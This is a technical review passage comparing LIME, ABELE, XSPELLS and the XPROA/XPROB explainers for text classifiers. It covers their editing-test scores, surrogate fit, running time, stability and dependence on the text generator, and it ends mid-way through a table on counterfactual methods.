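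| Explainer | Important words | Exemplars | Counter-exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | "bland", with a low score | none | none |
| ABELE | "bland"; outside word "good" | the input text, five times | "the desserts were very good."; "the desserts were very good either.", four times |
| XSPELLS | "within", "num", "days" | "the hashbrowns were bland."; "the only real german food." | "the mashed potato was good."; "great hotel at this." |
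| XPROA | "bland"; outside word "good" | "the ingredients were very bland."; "the sausage were very good." | "the desserts were pretty good."; "the rooms were very good." |
| XPROB | "bland"; outside words "great", "delicious", "excellent" | "the desserts were bland."; "desserts were the very bland." | "the desserts were very good."; "the were very excellent desserts." |

ABELE's five exemplars all repeat the input here, so they add nothing, but its first counter-exemplar is as clear as any in the table. The genetic search can also collapse to a single sentence unlike the input. For the Amazon title "i love this story", all five exemplars were "the best cd s classic classics! the beautiful", which shares no words with the title.

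XSPELLS gives some off-topic examples for a negative review of desserts. One exemplar is about German food and one counter-exemplar is about a hotel, and neither helps explain why the review is negative. XSPELLS did better on "i love this story", where every exemplar contained "love" or "loved" and "love" was the most frequent word.

The table's word list for XSPELLS is almost certainly a mistake. None of the ten sentences printed for XSPELLS contains "within", "num" or "days", which the 2021 paper lists with the same frequencies for the French textbook title. The counter-exemplar words, "atrocious", "dvd" and "used", also match the explanation of that title, and a generator trained on restaurant reviews is unlikely to write much about DVDs. Someone probably copied the lists into the wrong table in 2023, and they stayed there in 2024. In the five exemplars XSPELLS returned for the desserts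 review, "bland" and "only" each occur twice and every other noun or adjective occurs once, so the correct list might well have included "bland".

LIME also ranked "bland" first, but Cai and colleagues thought the word's score was too low for a classifier that is 99% confident. In 2023, they suspected that LIME's scores are inconsistent between decisions.

The low score may be correct. The 2021 paper gives LIME's scores for several two-word reviews labelled by an LSTM. In "great food.", LIME gave "great" 0.70 and "food" −0.24. In "horrible food.", it gave "horrible" only 0.04 and "food" −0.02, although the classifier was just as confident. When a review has two words, nearly all the weight in LIME's neighbourhood falls on the two variants with one word left, so the gap between the two scores is roughly the gap in confidence between those variants. That gap is 0.94 for the first review and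 0.06 for the second. Both figures imply that the classifier labelled "food." on its own as negative, with a confidence of about 0.94, so deleting "great" reverses the label while deleting "horrible" changes almost nothing.

A later LSTM labelled the desserts review, but it may have had a similar bias, since it labelled "the desserts were very clean." as negative. If the LSTM would label the review negative even without "bland", LIME is right to give the word little weight, because LIME's score measures the effect of removing it. XPROA and XPROB give the word more weight because their neighbourhoods contain sentences with "good" or "delicious" in its place, so their scores largely measure the effect of replacing it with a favourable word.

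### Editing the text as the explanation suggests

For their main test, Cai and colleagues turned each explanation into a series of edits. In the 2023 version, they masked every word of the input that scored above 0.1 in favour of the decision and repeated every word that scored below −0.1. Given LIME's scores for "great food.", they would mask "great" and repeat "food". If the explainer also scored words that weren't in the input, they inserted the ones that opposed the decision, using XPROB's method to find a suitable position.

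The confidence drop is the fall in the black box's confidence once all the edits are in place. Cai and colleagues use it to measure completeness, meaning whether the explanation found all the words that mattered. For compactness, meaning whether it put the important words first, they make the edits one at a time, starting with the highest score, and calculate

AOPC = (1/l) · Σ (b(x) − b(xᵢ)),

where b(x) is the black box's confidence in the original label, xᵢ is the text after i edits and l is the number of edits. Suppose three edits lower the confidence by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in total. The AOPC is the average, 0.70. If the most important word had come last, the drops might have been 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an AOPC of 0.37 for the same final drop.

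Each cell below gives the average confidence drop and then the AOPC. The random forest results are from 2023 and the others from 2024.

| Data and classifier | LIME | ABELE | XSPELLS | XPROA | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, forest | 0.370, 0.375 | 0.458, 0.395 | 0.250, 0.202 | 0.751, 0.591 | 0.690, 0.541 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 0.506, 0.594 | 0.448, 0.334 | 0.288, 0.225 | 0.827, 0.623 | 0.822, 0.658 |
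| Yelp, BERT | 0.366, 0.502 | 0.407, 0.328 | 0.231, 0.182 | 0.770, 0.629 | 0.760, 0.609 |
| Amazon, forest | 0.204, 0.235 | 0.235, 0.328 | 0.109, 0.107 | 0.503, 0.410 | 0.509, 0.411 |
| Amazon, LSTM | 0.343, 0.331 | 0.281, 0.273 | 0.067, 0.101 | 0.567, 0.437 | 0.582, 0.477 |
| Amazon, BERT | 0.346, 0.353 | 0.358, 0.316 | 0.096, 0.082 | 0.583, 0.484 | 0.584, 0.482 |

XPROA and XPROB lead in every row and XSPELLS comes last. LIME and ABELE are close together. ABELE has the larger confidence drop with the forests and BERT, and LIME has the larger one with the LSTMs.

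The cleanest comparison in the table is between ABELE and XPROA, because text-ABELE differs from XPROA only in its search. On Yelp with the LSTM, replacing the genetic search with XPROA's raises the confidence drop from 0.448 to 0.827. This is good evidence against the genetic search, at least on short reviews and with whatever settings Cai and colleagues gave it.

The fixed threshold of 0.1 may also put ABELE at a disadvantage. In a separate test on template sentences, ABELE gave sentiment adjectives an average score of only 0.139, so many decisive words could score below the threshold and stay in the text.

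The test suits XSPELLS poorly because XSPELLS gives word frequencies, not word scores, and the papers don't explain how the frequencies were turned into edits. If the same threshold of 0.1 applied, the results would often be odd. In "great food.", for example, the test would mask "food", which had a frequency of 0.11, and leave "great", which wasn't on the printed list. The low scores confirm that the word lists from XSPELLS are bad at identifying the words that matter, but they don't measure the exemplars and counter-exemplars, which are the main part of its explanations.

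The 2021 results are even worse for XSPELLS. That paper includes a baseline that deletes up to three random words and inserts a random word with a strong opposite sentiment. In all four combinations of dataset and classifier, these edits lowered the classifier's confidence more than edits made with the help of XSPELLS, for example by 0.247 against 0.132 on Yelp with the forest. XSPELLS did better in 2023, but the later papers leave the baseline out.

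### Deleting words and inserting them

LIME scores only the words of the input, so its scores can be used to choose words to mask or repeat, but not new words to insert. With XPROB, the edits can include both masking "bland" and inserting "great". This difference matters a lot when a classifier tends to predict "negative" by default. Masking "horrible" in "horrible food." would barely lower the classifier's confidence, and LIME's scores for that review are too low to trigger any edit. Inserting "delicious" might reverse the label immediately.

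LIME's results on Yelp with the LSTM are consistent with this. Its confidence drop averages 0.506 with a standard deviation of 0.424, which is close to the maximum of 0.5 for values between 0 and 1 with that average, so most reviews must have had either a very large drop or almost none. The papers don't report positive and negative reviews separately, so we can't tell whether the small drops came from the negative ones.

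Cai and colleagues acknowledge that inserting outside words gives their methods an advantage over LIME, but they argue that the choice of words must matter, because ABELE and XSPELLS also introduce outside words and still do no better than LIME overall. The random baseline's results support this argument. The baseline inserts a strongly opposed word every time, but it lowered the LSTM's confidence on Yelp by only 0.136, compared with 0.825 for XPROA and 0.564 for LIME.

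This shows that insertion alone isn't enough, but not how much of the gap between LIME and XPROA comes from insertion. The baseline deletes words at random, while XPROA removes the decisive word and adds an opposing one. A fairer control would mask the words LIME picked and then insert a random word of the opposite sentiment. Cai and colleagues could also have repeated the test with masking only, so that every explainer could make the same edits. Neither control appears in the three papers. Cai and colleagues have published the code for the 2021 experiments, along with the datasets, generators and classifiers, so other researchers could still run both controls.

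The test has a second bias, which favours LIME. A review with masked words is unnatural, like LIME's neighbours. Cai and colleagues object to using such texts as neighbours, yet they judge the explanations by the classifier's response to them. LIME's scores estimate what happens when words disappear, so masking words is close to the situation LIME was fitted to. A fall in confidence also doesn't show whether the missing word mattered or the classifier was reacting to the damaged sentence.

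### Why LIME's AOPC exceeds its confidence drop

LIME's AOPC is higher than its confidence drop in five of the table's six rows. This would be impossible if each edit lowered the confidence further, because the AOPC is the average of the drops measured after each edit, and the last drop would be the largest.

A likely reason is that the two averages cover different texts. If none of LIME's scores reaches 0.1, as with "horrible food.", there are no edits, so the confidence drop is zero. The AOPC has no value, because its formula divides by the number of edits, and the text probably drops out of that average. A less likely reason is that a later edit could undo part of an earlier one. For instance, repeating a word might push the confidence back up.

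Other figures in the papers also suggest this. Cai and colleagues report the average drop per edit, which can't be larger than the total drop on any text where the edits lowered the confidence. For XSPELLS in 2021, however, it was larger in all four combinations. On Yelp with the forest, for example, the drop was 0.170 per edit and 0.132 in total. For ABELE on Amazon with the forest, the 2023 figures are 0.320 per edit and 0.235 in total. These figures are easy to explain if many texts had no edits.

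If no later edit raised the confidence, LIME must have left at least 15% of the Yelp reviews unedited with the LSTM (0.506/0.594 ≈ 0.85) and at least 27% with BERT. Counting those reviews as zero would lower LIME's AOPC for the LSTM from 0.594 to 0.506 or less. The published figures make LIME look almost as compact as XPROA, which scored 0.623, but they probably leave out the reviews LIME left unedited.

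The drop per edit isn't a better measure. LIME, which made the fewest edits, scored highest on it for Yelp with the LSTM, at 0.410 compared with 0.320 for XPROA. Cai and colleagues point out that the total drop can't exceed 1, so if the first edit already reverses the label, every further edit lowers the average, even if it changes an important word.

### How well the surrogates fit

Cai and colleagues measure correctness by how well the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions on the neighbourhood. The 2024 results for the LSTM on Yelp are as follows.

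| Explainer | R² | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.757 | 0.954 |
| ABELE | 0.867 | 0.941 |
| XSPELLS | – | 1.000 |
| XPROA | 0.864 | 0.958 |
| XPROB | 0.833 | 0.945 |

XSPELLS has a fidelity of 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.000 in every combination of dataset and classifier. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the decision tree, which can memorise its neighbourhood, so the perfect score is compatible with XSPELLS's poor results in the editing test.

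The R² values are also hard to compare, because more inputs make it easier for a surrogate to fit well. LIME fits about nine coefficients to thousands of variants, while XPROA fits one for every word in a neighbourhood of at most 400 sentences, which could mean hundreds. Cai and colleagues find it surprising that XPROA and XPROB fit better than LIME even though outside words give their surrogates many more inputs. Unless they tested the surrogates on held-out neighbours, which they don't mention, some of the advantage comes from the extra inputs alone.

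ABELE's results show that R² is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. On Yelp with the LSTM, its R² is slightly higher than XPROA's, but its confidence drop is only about half as large. A surrogate can easily fit a neighbourhood that consists mostly of a few repeated sentences, but it learns very little from it.

LIME's R² does point to a weakness on Yelp with BERT, where it falls to 0.514. The linear surrogate accounts for only about half of the variation in BERT's outputs on the shortened reviews, probably because BERT responds to combinations of words that separate word scores can't represent.

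In 2021, Cai and colleagues measured correctness differently. If the scores are right, words with higher scores should have larger effects, so they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 and checked how much the average drop per edit increased. LIME improved most in three of the four combinations, and XPROA in the fourth. On Yelp with the LSTM, the gain was 0.230 for LIME and 0.206 for XPROA, while XSPELLS got slightly worse. Cai and colleagues attribute LIME's lead to its lower starting point, which left more room to improve. This may be part of the reason, but the measure depends on whether the scores rank the words correctly. R² and fidelity, which replaced it in 2023, don't test that directly.

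### Running time

The three explainers differ much more in speed than in quality. The table gives the average seconds per Yelp review in 2024.

| Explainer | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.023 | 0.151 |
| ABELE | 233 | 370 |
| XSPELLS | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| XPROA | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| XPROB | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the LSTM, explaining all 4,000 test reviews would take LIME about a minute and a half, XSPELLS 12 hours and ABELE nearly 11 days. These times don't include training the generator, which the user has to do once for each kind of text.

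LIME spends most of its time running the black box, because deleting words takes almost none. It therefore takes six or seven times as long when BERT replaces the LSTM. XSPELLS takes about the same time with both, which suggests that it spends most of its time generating sentences. In each generation, ABELE has to decode its population of vectors into sentences and run the black box to label them before it can calculate the vectors' fitness.

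The figure for ABELE is less certain than the others. In 2023, Cai and colleagues reported 62 seconds per review for the same dataset and type of classifier, with the same quality scores, and they don't explain the increase to 233. Even at 62 seconds, ABELE would be more than four times slower than XSPELLS was in that paper, and several thousand times slower than LIME. A user can wait a minute or even six for an explanation of a single disputed decision, but ABELE is hardly practical for debugging a classifier by looking through hundreds of explanations.

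## Whether similar sentences get similar explanations

The editing test evaluates one explanation at a time, but someone who reads many explanations also needs them to be consistent. Researchers call this stability, a word they use for two properties. An explainer is stable across inputs if it gives similar texts similar explanations, and stable across runs if it gives the same text the same explanation every time. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) uses the word only for repeated runs, whereas *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, lists both properties under one heading. The survey also warns that users who see unstable explanations can't tell whether the explainer or the classifier is at fault.

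### Five versions of one sentence

Real collections of reviews contain few groups of nearly identical texts, so in 2023 Cai and colleagues wrote their own. They used five templates:

- [adjective] [noun]
- Very [adjective] [noun]
- The [noun] is [adjective]
- A very [adjective] [noun]
- This is a very [adjective] [noun]

They filled these with every pairing of 20 adjectives and 10 nouns, which gave 200 cases of five sentences each. The black box was the Yelp LSTM. Half the adjectives were the ones it most confidently labelled positive on their own, such as "delicious", and the other half were the ones it most confidently labelled negative, such as "bland". For the nouns, such as "soup", its confidence was close to 0.5 when they appeared alone. The LSTM's confidence barely changed within a case, with an average standard deviation of 0.005, so Cai and colleagues expected the scores of the adjective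 and the noun to stay nearly constant too.

For each case, they calculated the mean size of a word's five scores and their standard deviation, then averaged both over all cases. The "deviation ÷ mean" column is calculated from those averages and doesn't appear in their papers.

| Explainer | Adjectives: mean, deviation | Deviation ÷ mean | Nouns: mean, deviation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
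| LIME | 0.441, 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.043, 0.062 | 0.819 |
| ABELE | 0.139, 0.062 | 0.45 | 0.064, 0.055 | 0.863 |
| XPROA | 0.441, 0.148 | 0.34 | 0.035, 0.055 | 0.776 |
| XPROB | 0.551, 0.082 | 0.15 | 0.019, 0.019 | 0.888 |

The 2024 paper omits the cosine similarities and repeats the other figures, apart from a noun deviation of 0.054 for ABELE, so it is not a second experiment. The XPROB figures probably describe the 2023 version, since they didn't change when Cai and colleagues revised the method.

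XSPELLS is missing from this comparison because it doesn't score every word of the input. If "soup" occurs in none of its example sentences, the word has no score to compare. Its developers had compared lists of words instead, and LIME did slightly better on that test.

### What the measures capture

ABELE has the lowest deviation for adjectives, but its scores are also less than a third of the size of LIME's. Dividing all of an explainer's scores by ten would also divide its deviation by ten, without making its explanations more consistent. Relative to the size of the scores, XPROB is the most stable of the four explainers, LIME is second and ABELE is last. Cai and colleagues partly conceded this in 2024, noting that ABELE's small scores contribute to its low deviation. Dividing deviation by the size of the scores makes little sense for the nouns, whose average scores are close to zero.

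The cosine similarity treats the two scores from each sentence as a vector and compares the directions of the vectors within a case, regardless of their lengths. The scores (0.50, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.01) have a similarity of 1, because the adjective's score is ten times the noun's in both. Cai and colleagues added this measure because the longer templates add words, which might rescale all the scores. ABELE is more stable than LIME by this measure, at 0.863 against 0.819.

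LIME's similarity of 0.819 is surprisingly low given its other figures. Two vectors one standard deviation to either side of its averages would be about (0.55, 0.10) and (0.33, −0.02), and even these have a similarity of 0.97. Some sentences must therefore have had scores in very different proportions from the rest. Both scores may have been close to zero in these sentences, so that a tiny change could reverse the vector's direction. The papers don't show which sentences these were or how much the similarity varied between cases, so ABELE's lead could come from a small number of cases.

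None of these measures tests whether the scores are correct. An explainer that gave every word a score of 0.1 would be perfectly stable. The correct scores may also differ across the five templates. Suppose the LSTM's confidence in "positive" is 1 for both "great soup" and "this is a very great soup", but 0.5 for "soup" and 0.3 for "this is a very soup". Deleting "great" then lowers the confidence by 0.5 in the first sentence and by 0.7 in the second, so an explainer that accurately measures the effect of deletions should give "great" different scores in the two sentences.

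### Why ABELE gives similar scores

Cai and colleagues attribute ABELE's stability to its genetic search. For similar inputs, the search converges on the same parts of the latent space, so the surrogates learn from similar neighbourhoods and produce similar scores. If "great soup" and "the soup is great" both lead to the same few sentences, the regression uses nearly the same data both times.

This is the same collapse that fills ABELE's explanations with repeated sentences, so the stability is hardly an advantage. The collapse could also explain the small scores. For the title "excellent sta for beginning french students.", ABELE's five exemplars were all "excellent sta for beginning french philosophy." and its five counter-exemplars were all "please sta for the french courses." Three words differ between these two sentences, so the regression will tend to spread the credit over all three.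 In the template test, ABELE scored adjectives only about twice as high as neutral nouns, while LIME scored them about ten times as high.

XPROA has the opposite problem. Its varied neighbourhoods contain many words that are not in the input, and Cai and colleagues suggest that these words make the scores of the input's own words less consistent.

### "Great" and "food" in real reviews

Before the template test, Cai and colleagues compared explanations of a few two-word Yelp reviews in their 2021 paper. A positive score means the word supports the predicted label. The XSPELLS column gives the two most frequent words they printed. An asterisk marks words from the counter-exemplars.

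| Review | XPROA | LIME | XSPELLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| great food. | great 0.69, food 0.05 | great 0.70, food −0.24 | food, italian* |
| great sushi. | great 0.62, sushi 0.12 | great 0.56, sushi −0.11 | salsa, guys |
| great pizza. | great 0.70, pizza 0.01 | great 0.73, pizza −0.27 | good, food |
| amazing food. | amazing 0.64, food −0.01 | amazing 0.70, food −0.24 | good, food |
| horrible food. | horrible 0.45, food 0.02 | horrible 0.04, food −0.02 | best\*, good\* |
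| bad food. | bad 0.43, food 0.02 | bad 0.04, food −0.02 | always, story* |

XPROA and LIME both score "great" consistently, but LIME's score for "food" changes from −0.24 to −0.02 when the adjective changes. The lists from XSPELLS vary more, and none of them includes "great". The lists for "great food." and "great pizza." share only the word "food", and the list for "great sushi." shares no words with either.

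Cai and colleagues suggest that LIME has too few variants to learn from. A two-word review has only four, including the review itself and the empty text. These would be enough to estimate two scores and a constant if each had a reasonable weight, but LIME's default settings give almost all the weight to the two one-word texts. About 1,250 of the 5,000 draws contain only "great" and another 1,250 contain only "food", and each group has a total weight of roughly 630. The full review has a weight of 1, and the 2,500 empty texts have a combined weight of 0.8.

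The two one-word variants determine the difference between the scores but not their sum, because each contains exactly one of the words. Only the full review and the empty text help determine the sum, and their weight is so small that the ridge penalty on large coefficients affects it just as much. The penalty is negligible for longer texts, but here it cuts the sum roughly in half.

Suppose the LSTM's confidence in "positive" is 1 for "great food." and "great.", and 0.06 for "food." and the empty text. Scores of 0.94 for "great" and 0 for "food" would then fit all four texts perfectly. With its default penalty, LIME would instead return 0.70 and −0.24, exactly the published scores. The same calculation, using 0.06 for the empty text and the gap between the two scores from the table, reproduces LIME's scores for the other five reviews to within 0.01. The −0.24 for "food" is therefore probably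 an artefact of the penalty. The low score for "horrible", however, reflects the LSTM's tendency to label even "food." as negative.

The penalty probably also affected the template test, but only for the shortest template. If the LSTM's confidence is 0.5 for both "soup" and the empty text, and 1 for any text with "great", LIME gives "great" 0.37 and "soup" −0.13 in "great soup". In the four longer sentences, it gives "great" about 0.50 and "soup" about 0. This difference alone produces a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06 for each word, nearly as large as LIME's published deviation for nouns and about half its deviation for adjectives. Lowering the penalty would remove this part of the instability.

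### When the classifier is unstable

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares how stable explanations are under small changes to the text for LIME and leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn and records the effect. The test used BERT as the black box and 180 texts from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. After the changes, the top word was different in 74% of cases for LIME and 59% for leave-one-out. The overlap between the top five words before and after was 0.51 for LIME and 0.55 for leave-one-out, where 1 means identical sets. Leave-one-out involves no random sampling, so some of LIME's disadvantage may come from variation between runs.

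The choice of classifier made a larger difference. With leave-one-out, the top-five overlap averaged 0.60 to 0.62 for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, but 0.85 to 0.89 for four larger, text-generating language models. The explainer was the same, so the instability came largely from the classifiers. An explanation that changes after a small edit may therefore be correct, because the edit may have changed which words the classifier relies on.

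### Repeated runs on the same text

LIME should vary very little between runs on the template sentences, but it is less predictable on longer texts. The template sentences have at most six distinct words and so at most 64 variants, and 5,000 draws include each variant many times.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, kept the texts and classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT) the same and varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000. They compared each explanation with one from the default 5,000 samples. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets but 71.5% on IMDB film reviews, and they found larger differences on longer texts. On IMDB with fewer than about 4,000 samples, slight changes in the number of samples produced very different explanations, and the variation shrank as the number grew.

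These figures combine the effects of sample size and random draws, so they don't show how much two runs with 5,000 samples would differ. Burger and colleagues also point out that an earlier study greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it used only 500 samples.

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes the problem in much longer texts, pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5,000 samples, LIME's explanations changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME several times on hundreds of reports, the researchers concluded that repeatable explanations needed about 50,000 samples, which increased the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Random error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many samples should cut it only about threefold.

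*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that sampled Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, share this weakness with LIME. Their word rankings correlated poorly across five random seeds, especially for long texts.

Findings differ somewhat on how stable LIME is. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) calls it relatively stable, based on a simulation of its regression step. The regression had a small condition number, so small errors in its data don't grow into large errors in the scores. This is compatible with the other results, because even a stable regression will give different scores if the random draws give it different data. The finding also doesn't hold for two-word reviews, because their variants barely determine the sum of the scores.

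Run-to-run variation also complicates comparisons between inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation by rerunning LIME on unchanged data before grouping numerical values into bins. The data were tables, not text. Binning changed LIME's scores by more than rerunning did in only two of six conditions. Without the reruns, the changes in the other four would have looked like effects of the binning.

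*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a fixed random seed or a deterministic way of choosing the variants. A fixed seed makes an explanation reproducible, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. If "bland" ranks first with one seed and fourth with another, fixing the seed hides the disagreement. Running LIME with several seeds reveals it, though *Green LIME* (2025) notes that methods based on repeated runs need a lot of computation.

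LIME can be rerun quickly on short reviews because each run takes only a fraction of a second. Ten runs of ABELE on one Yelp review would take about 39 minutes at the speed measured in 2024. Cai and colleagues do not report repeated runs of ABELE or XSPELLS on the same sentence in any of their three papers, although both methods depend on random draws.

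## How far the explanation depends on the text generator

ABELE and XSPELLS can test the black box only on sentences that their autoencoder generates. The autoencoder is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its internals why one vector decodes to "the hashbrowns were bland" and another to a sentence about German food. Critics therefore object that these methods use one black box to explain another.

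Cai and colleagues suspect that the text generator, the second black box, is more complicated than the classifier it helps to explain. They point out that researchers can readily fine-tune a generative model to classify texts but can't fine-tune a classifier to write them, which suggests that a generator has to learn more about language. This complexity makes errors in the generator's output harder to trace, though it doesn't make the output wrong.

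How much the generator's opacity matters depends on the kind of explanation. Users can check a counter-exemplar without trusting the generator, by running the black box on "the desserts were very good." and seeing the label change. Word scores and tree rules are harder to check because they summarise hundreds of neighbours, most of which the user never sees, and another generator would have written different ones. An explanation can also miss the effect of words the generator never writes, so if "sausage" never appears, the user won't learn that the classifier treats it as a sign of a bad review. Cai and colleagues warn that generators may be biased, and want them certified in some way before anyone uses them in an explainer.

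### What a generator has to do

Cai and colleagues require two properties of the generator. It must reproduce the input text, so that the neighbourhood forms around the right sentence. It must also give similar texts nearby vectors, so that a small step in the latent space leads to a similar sentence. A generator can have one property without the other. For example, it might reproduce the desserts review perfectly but decode a slightly shifted vector to a complaint about parking.

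A VAE tends to fail at reproduction because of the way it is trained. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each latent number. If the encoder represents a text by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for that number is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but if every text had these values, the vector would contain no information about the text. A precise value such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 to the loss. The encoder therefore stores a detail of the sentence only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the penalty.

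A DAAE applies no such penalty to individual texts. Its discriminator only checks whether the vectors of many texts, taken together, resemble random draws from a bell curve, so each text can keep an exact position.

### Replacing the generator in XPROA

To measure how much the generator matters, Cai and colleagues used XPROA to explain the LSTM's predictions on the Amazon titles with eight generators. Four were DAAEs and four were VAEs with the same network structure, and each type was tested with latent vectors of 32, 64, 96 and 128 numbers. The rest of XPROA stayed the same.

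The reconstruction loss in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original words. It must be a total for the whole title, since guessing at random among 10,000 words would give a loss of only 9.2 per word. The next column converts this total into a typical probability for each correct word, assuming titles of average length.

| Generator | Latent numbers | Reconstruction loss | Probability per word | Confidence drop | AOPC |
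|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAE | 32 | 11.77 | 25% | 0.464 | 0.373 |
| DAAE | 64 | 5.47 | 52% | 0.528 | 0.411 |
| DAAE | 96 | 4.18 | 61% | 0.557 | 0.435 |
| DAAE | 128 | 3.93 | 63% | 0.567 | 0.437 |
| VAE | 32 | 25.23 | 5% | 0.329 | 0.289 |
| VAE | 64 | 25.72 | 5% | 0.268 | 0.235 |
| VAE | 96 | 27.00 | 4% | 0.296 | 0.264 |
| VAE | 128 | 27.75 | 4% | 0.332 | 0.299 |

With a DAAE, a wider vector improves both the reconstructions and the explanations, but the gains level off at about 96 numbers. With a VAE, a wider vector doesn't improve the reconstructions, and the confidence drop goes down and up again without a clear pattern.

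The choice of text generator has a large effect on XPROA's confidence drop. LIME scored 0.343 on the same data. XPROA does much better than that with any of the DAAEs and slightly worse with any of the VAEs. At a width of 128, switching from the DAAE to the VAE worsens XPROA's score by 0.235. Replacing its search with ABELE's genetic search worsened the score by 0.286, so the choice of generator matters nearly as much as the choice of search.

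The experiment doesn't show which of the two properties is responsible, because the VAEs reproduce texts far worse than even the narrowest DAAE and their latent spaces are probably organised differently too. Shen and colleagues showed that an adversarial autoencoder without the denoising task can reproduce its inputs perfectly without keeping similar ones together, so testing XPROA with one would help to separate the two explanations. If XPROA did badly, the organisation of the latent space would be responsible.

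The VAEs may also have been poorly trained. Their loss doesn't fall as the vector gets wider, possibly because the decoder largely ignores the vector. Bowman and colleagues needed special measures to prevent this, and Cai and colleagues don't mention using any. They also don't report training a generator more than once with the same settings, so some of the variation among the VAEs could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a bad generator ruins XPROA's explanations, but weaker evidence that every VAE is a bad generator.

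### A warning about a book

One title in the test set was "stay the hell away from this book". The LSTM labelled it negative with a confidence of 0.86. The table shows some of the neighbours that Cai and colleagues printed for it.

| Explainer | Exemplars | Counter-exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| XPROA with a DAAE | "stay the hell away for this book"; "stay the critics away in this book" | "enjoy the movie away from this book" |
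| XPROA with a VAE | "where s roy with the rest?"; "where is jamie lee s a?" | "where s roy with my mind"; "where s the new wave" |
| XPROB | "stay the hell away for this book"; "from the hell" | "hell is a great book"; "stay away from this book" |

The VAE's sentences share only the word "the" with the title. A regression can't estimate the effect of "stay", "hell" or "away" from texts that never contain them, so the scores for these words give no information about the classifier. The surrogate could still fit its neighbourhood well, because that only requires matching the LSTM's labels for sentences about Roy.

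The most informative sentence in the table is XPROB's last counter-exemplar, "stay away from this book". The LSTM labels it positive, so a negative label for this warning apparently depends on the words "the hell". LIME can also produce this sentence by deleting "the" and "hell", so deletion doesn't always produce broken text.

### What the swap implies for ABELE and XSPELLS

Cai and colleagues ran this test only on XPROA, because it was the best of the generator-based explainers and they had limited space. The text version of ABELE would probably have the same problem. Its fitness function rewards closeness to the input's vector, so if that vector decodes to a sentence about Roy, the search will settle around the wrong text.

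The generator's effect on XSPELLS is harder to predict. XSPELLS's random draws are already far from the input, so they have less locality to lose. Lampridis and colleagues ran XSPELLS with two generators and found no significant difference in usefulness. But they measured usefulness by how well whole sentences identify the input's label, and a generator could do well on that test while still producing misleading word lists.

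In the comparisons with LIME and ABELE, Cai and colleagues ran XSPELLS with a DAAE instead of its original VAE. Its poor results there must therefore have causes other than the VAE, such as the random sampling or the conversion of word frequencies into edits. The swap experiment suggests that XSPELLS might have done even worse with a VAE, but nobody has measured this.

### Editing by rule

XPROB avoids the problem by editing real reviews according to explicit word probabilities. It still depends on outside data, because both the reviews and the probabilities come from a collection of texts. Cai and colleagues varied the size of this collection, again using the Amazon titles and the LSTM, and repeated the test after revising the method.

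| Texts in the collection | Confidence drop, 2023 version | Confidence drop, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.539 | 0.478 |
| 5,000 | 0.593 | 0.543 |
| 10,000 | 0.595 | 0.557 |
| 20,000 | 0.607 | 0.582 |
| 40,000 | 0.609 | 0.584 |
| 80,000 | 0.606 | 0.593 |

With 5,000 texts, both versions come close to or exceed XPROA's 0.567, while XPROA's generator needed 200,000 texts for training. They are therefore more practical for anyone with a small collection.

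Cai and colleagues also conclude that XPROB is less sensitive to its outside resource than XPROA is to its generator, but their figures don't quite support this. The 2024 version's confidence drop rises by 0.115 from the smallest collection to the largest, and XPROA's rises by 0.103 from the narrowest DAAE to the widest. XPROA looks much more sensitive only when the VAEs are included. The two tests also vary different things, since nobody retrained the DAAE on 5,000 texts.

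XPROB trades grammatical accuracy for openness. Its neighbours for the book title include "this from the book away!", and those for the French textbook include "beginning a ridiculous sta to a french students." Checking more than one word on either side of an edit would give more grammatical sentences but allow fewer edits, and if XPROB had to match the whole sentence, it could only reproduce texts already in the collection. XPROB also chooses the best edit at each step without considering how the next edit will affect the sentence. Cai and colleagues suggest regularly restructuring the edited sentences to fix this.

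### Open and opaque methods compared

Cai and colleagues developed both XPROA and XPROB, so an outside comparison is useful. *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2024) compares six methods of finding counter-exemplars, including XSPELLS but not LIME or ABELE.

They call a method transparent if it changes the words directly and opaque if it changes an encoded form of the text. SEDC, the most transparent of the six, masks the words to which the classifier is most sensitive. Delaunay and colleagues developed two others themselves:

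- Growing Net takes replacements from WordNet, a dictionary that links words to their synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. It makes 2,000 copies of the text and replaces one word in each. If no label changes, it replaces two words, then three, and so on.
- Growing Language works in the same way but takes its replacements from words with similar vectors in a language model. It accepts less similar words if it can't change the label otherwise.

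XSPELLS and cfGAN, which uses a generative adversarial network, are at the opaque end. Polyjuice is in between because it rewrites the text with a language model but lets the user specify the type of change.

Delaunay and colleagues tested the methods on genuine and fake news headlines, text messages that might be spam, and short film reviews. They explained 100 texts per dataset for each of three black boxes: a random forest, a simple neural network and a classifier based on DistilBERT. The table gives the share of texts for which each method found a counter-exemplar, averaged over the three black boxes, and the range of average running times.

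| Method | Headlines | Spam | Film reviews | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
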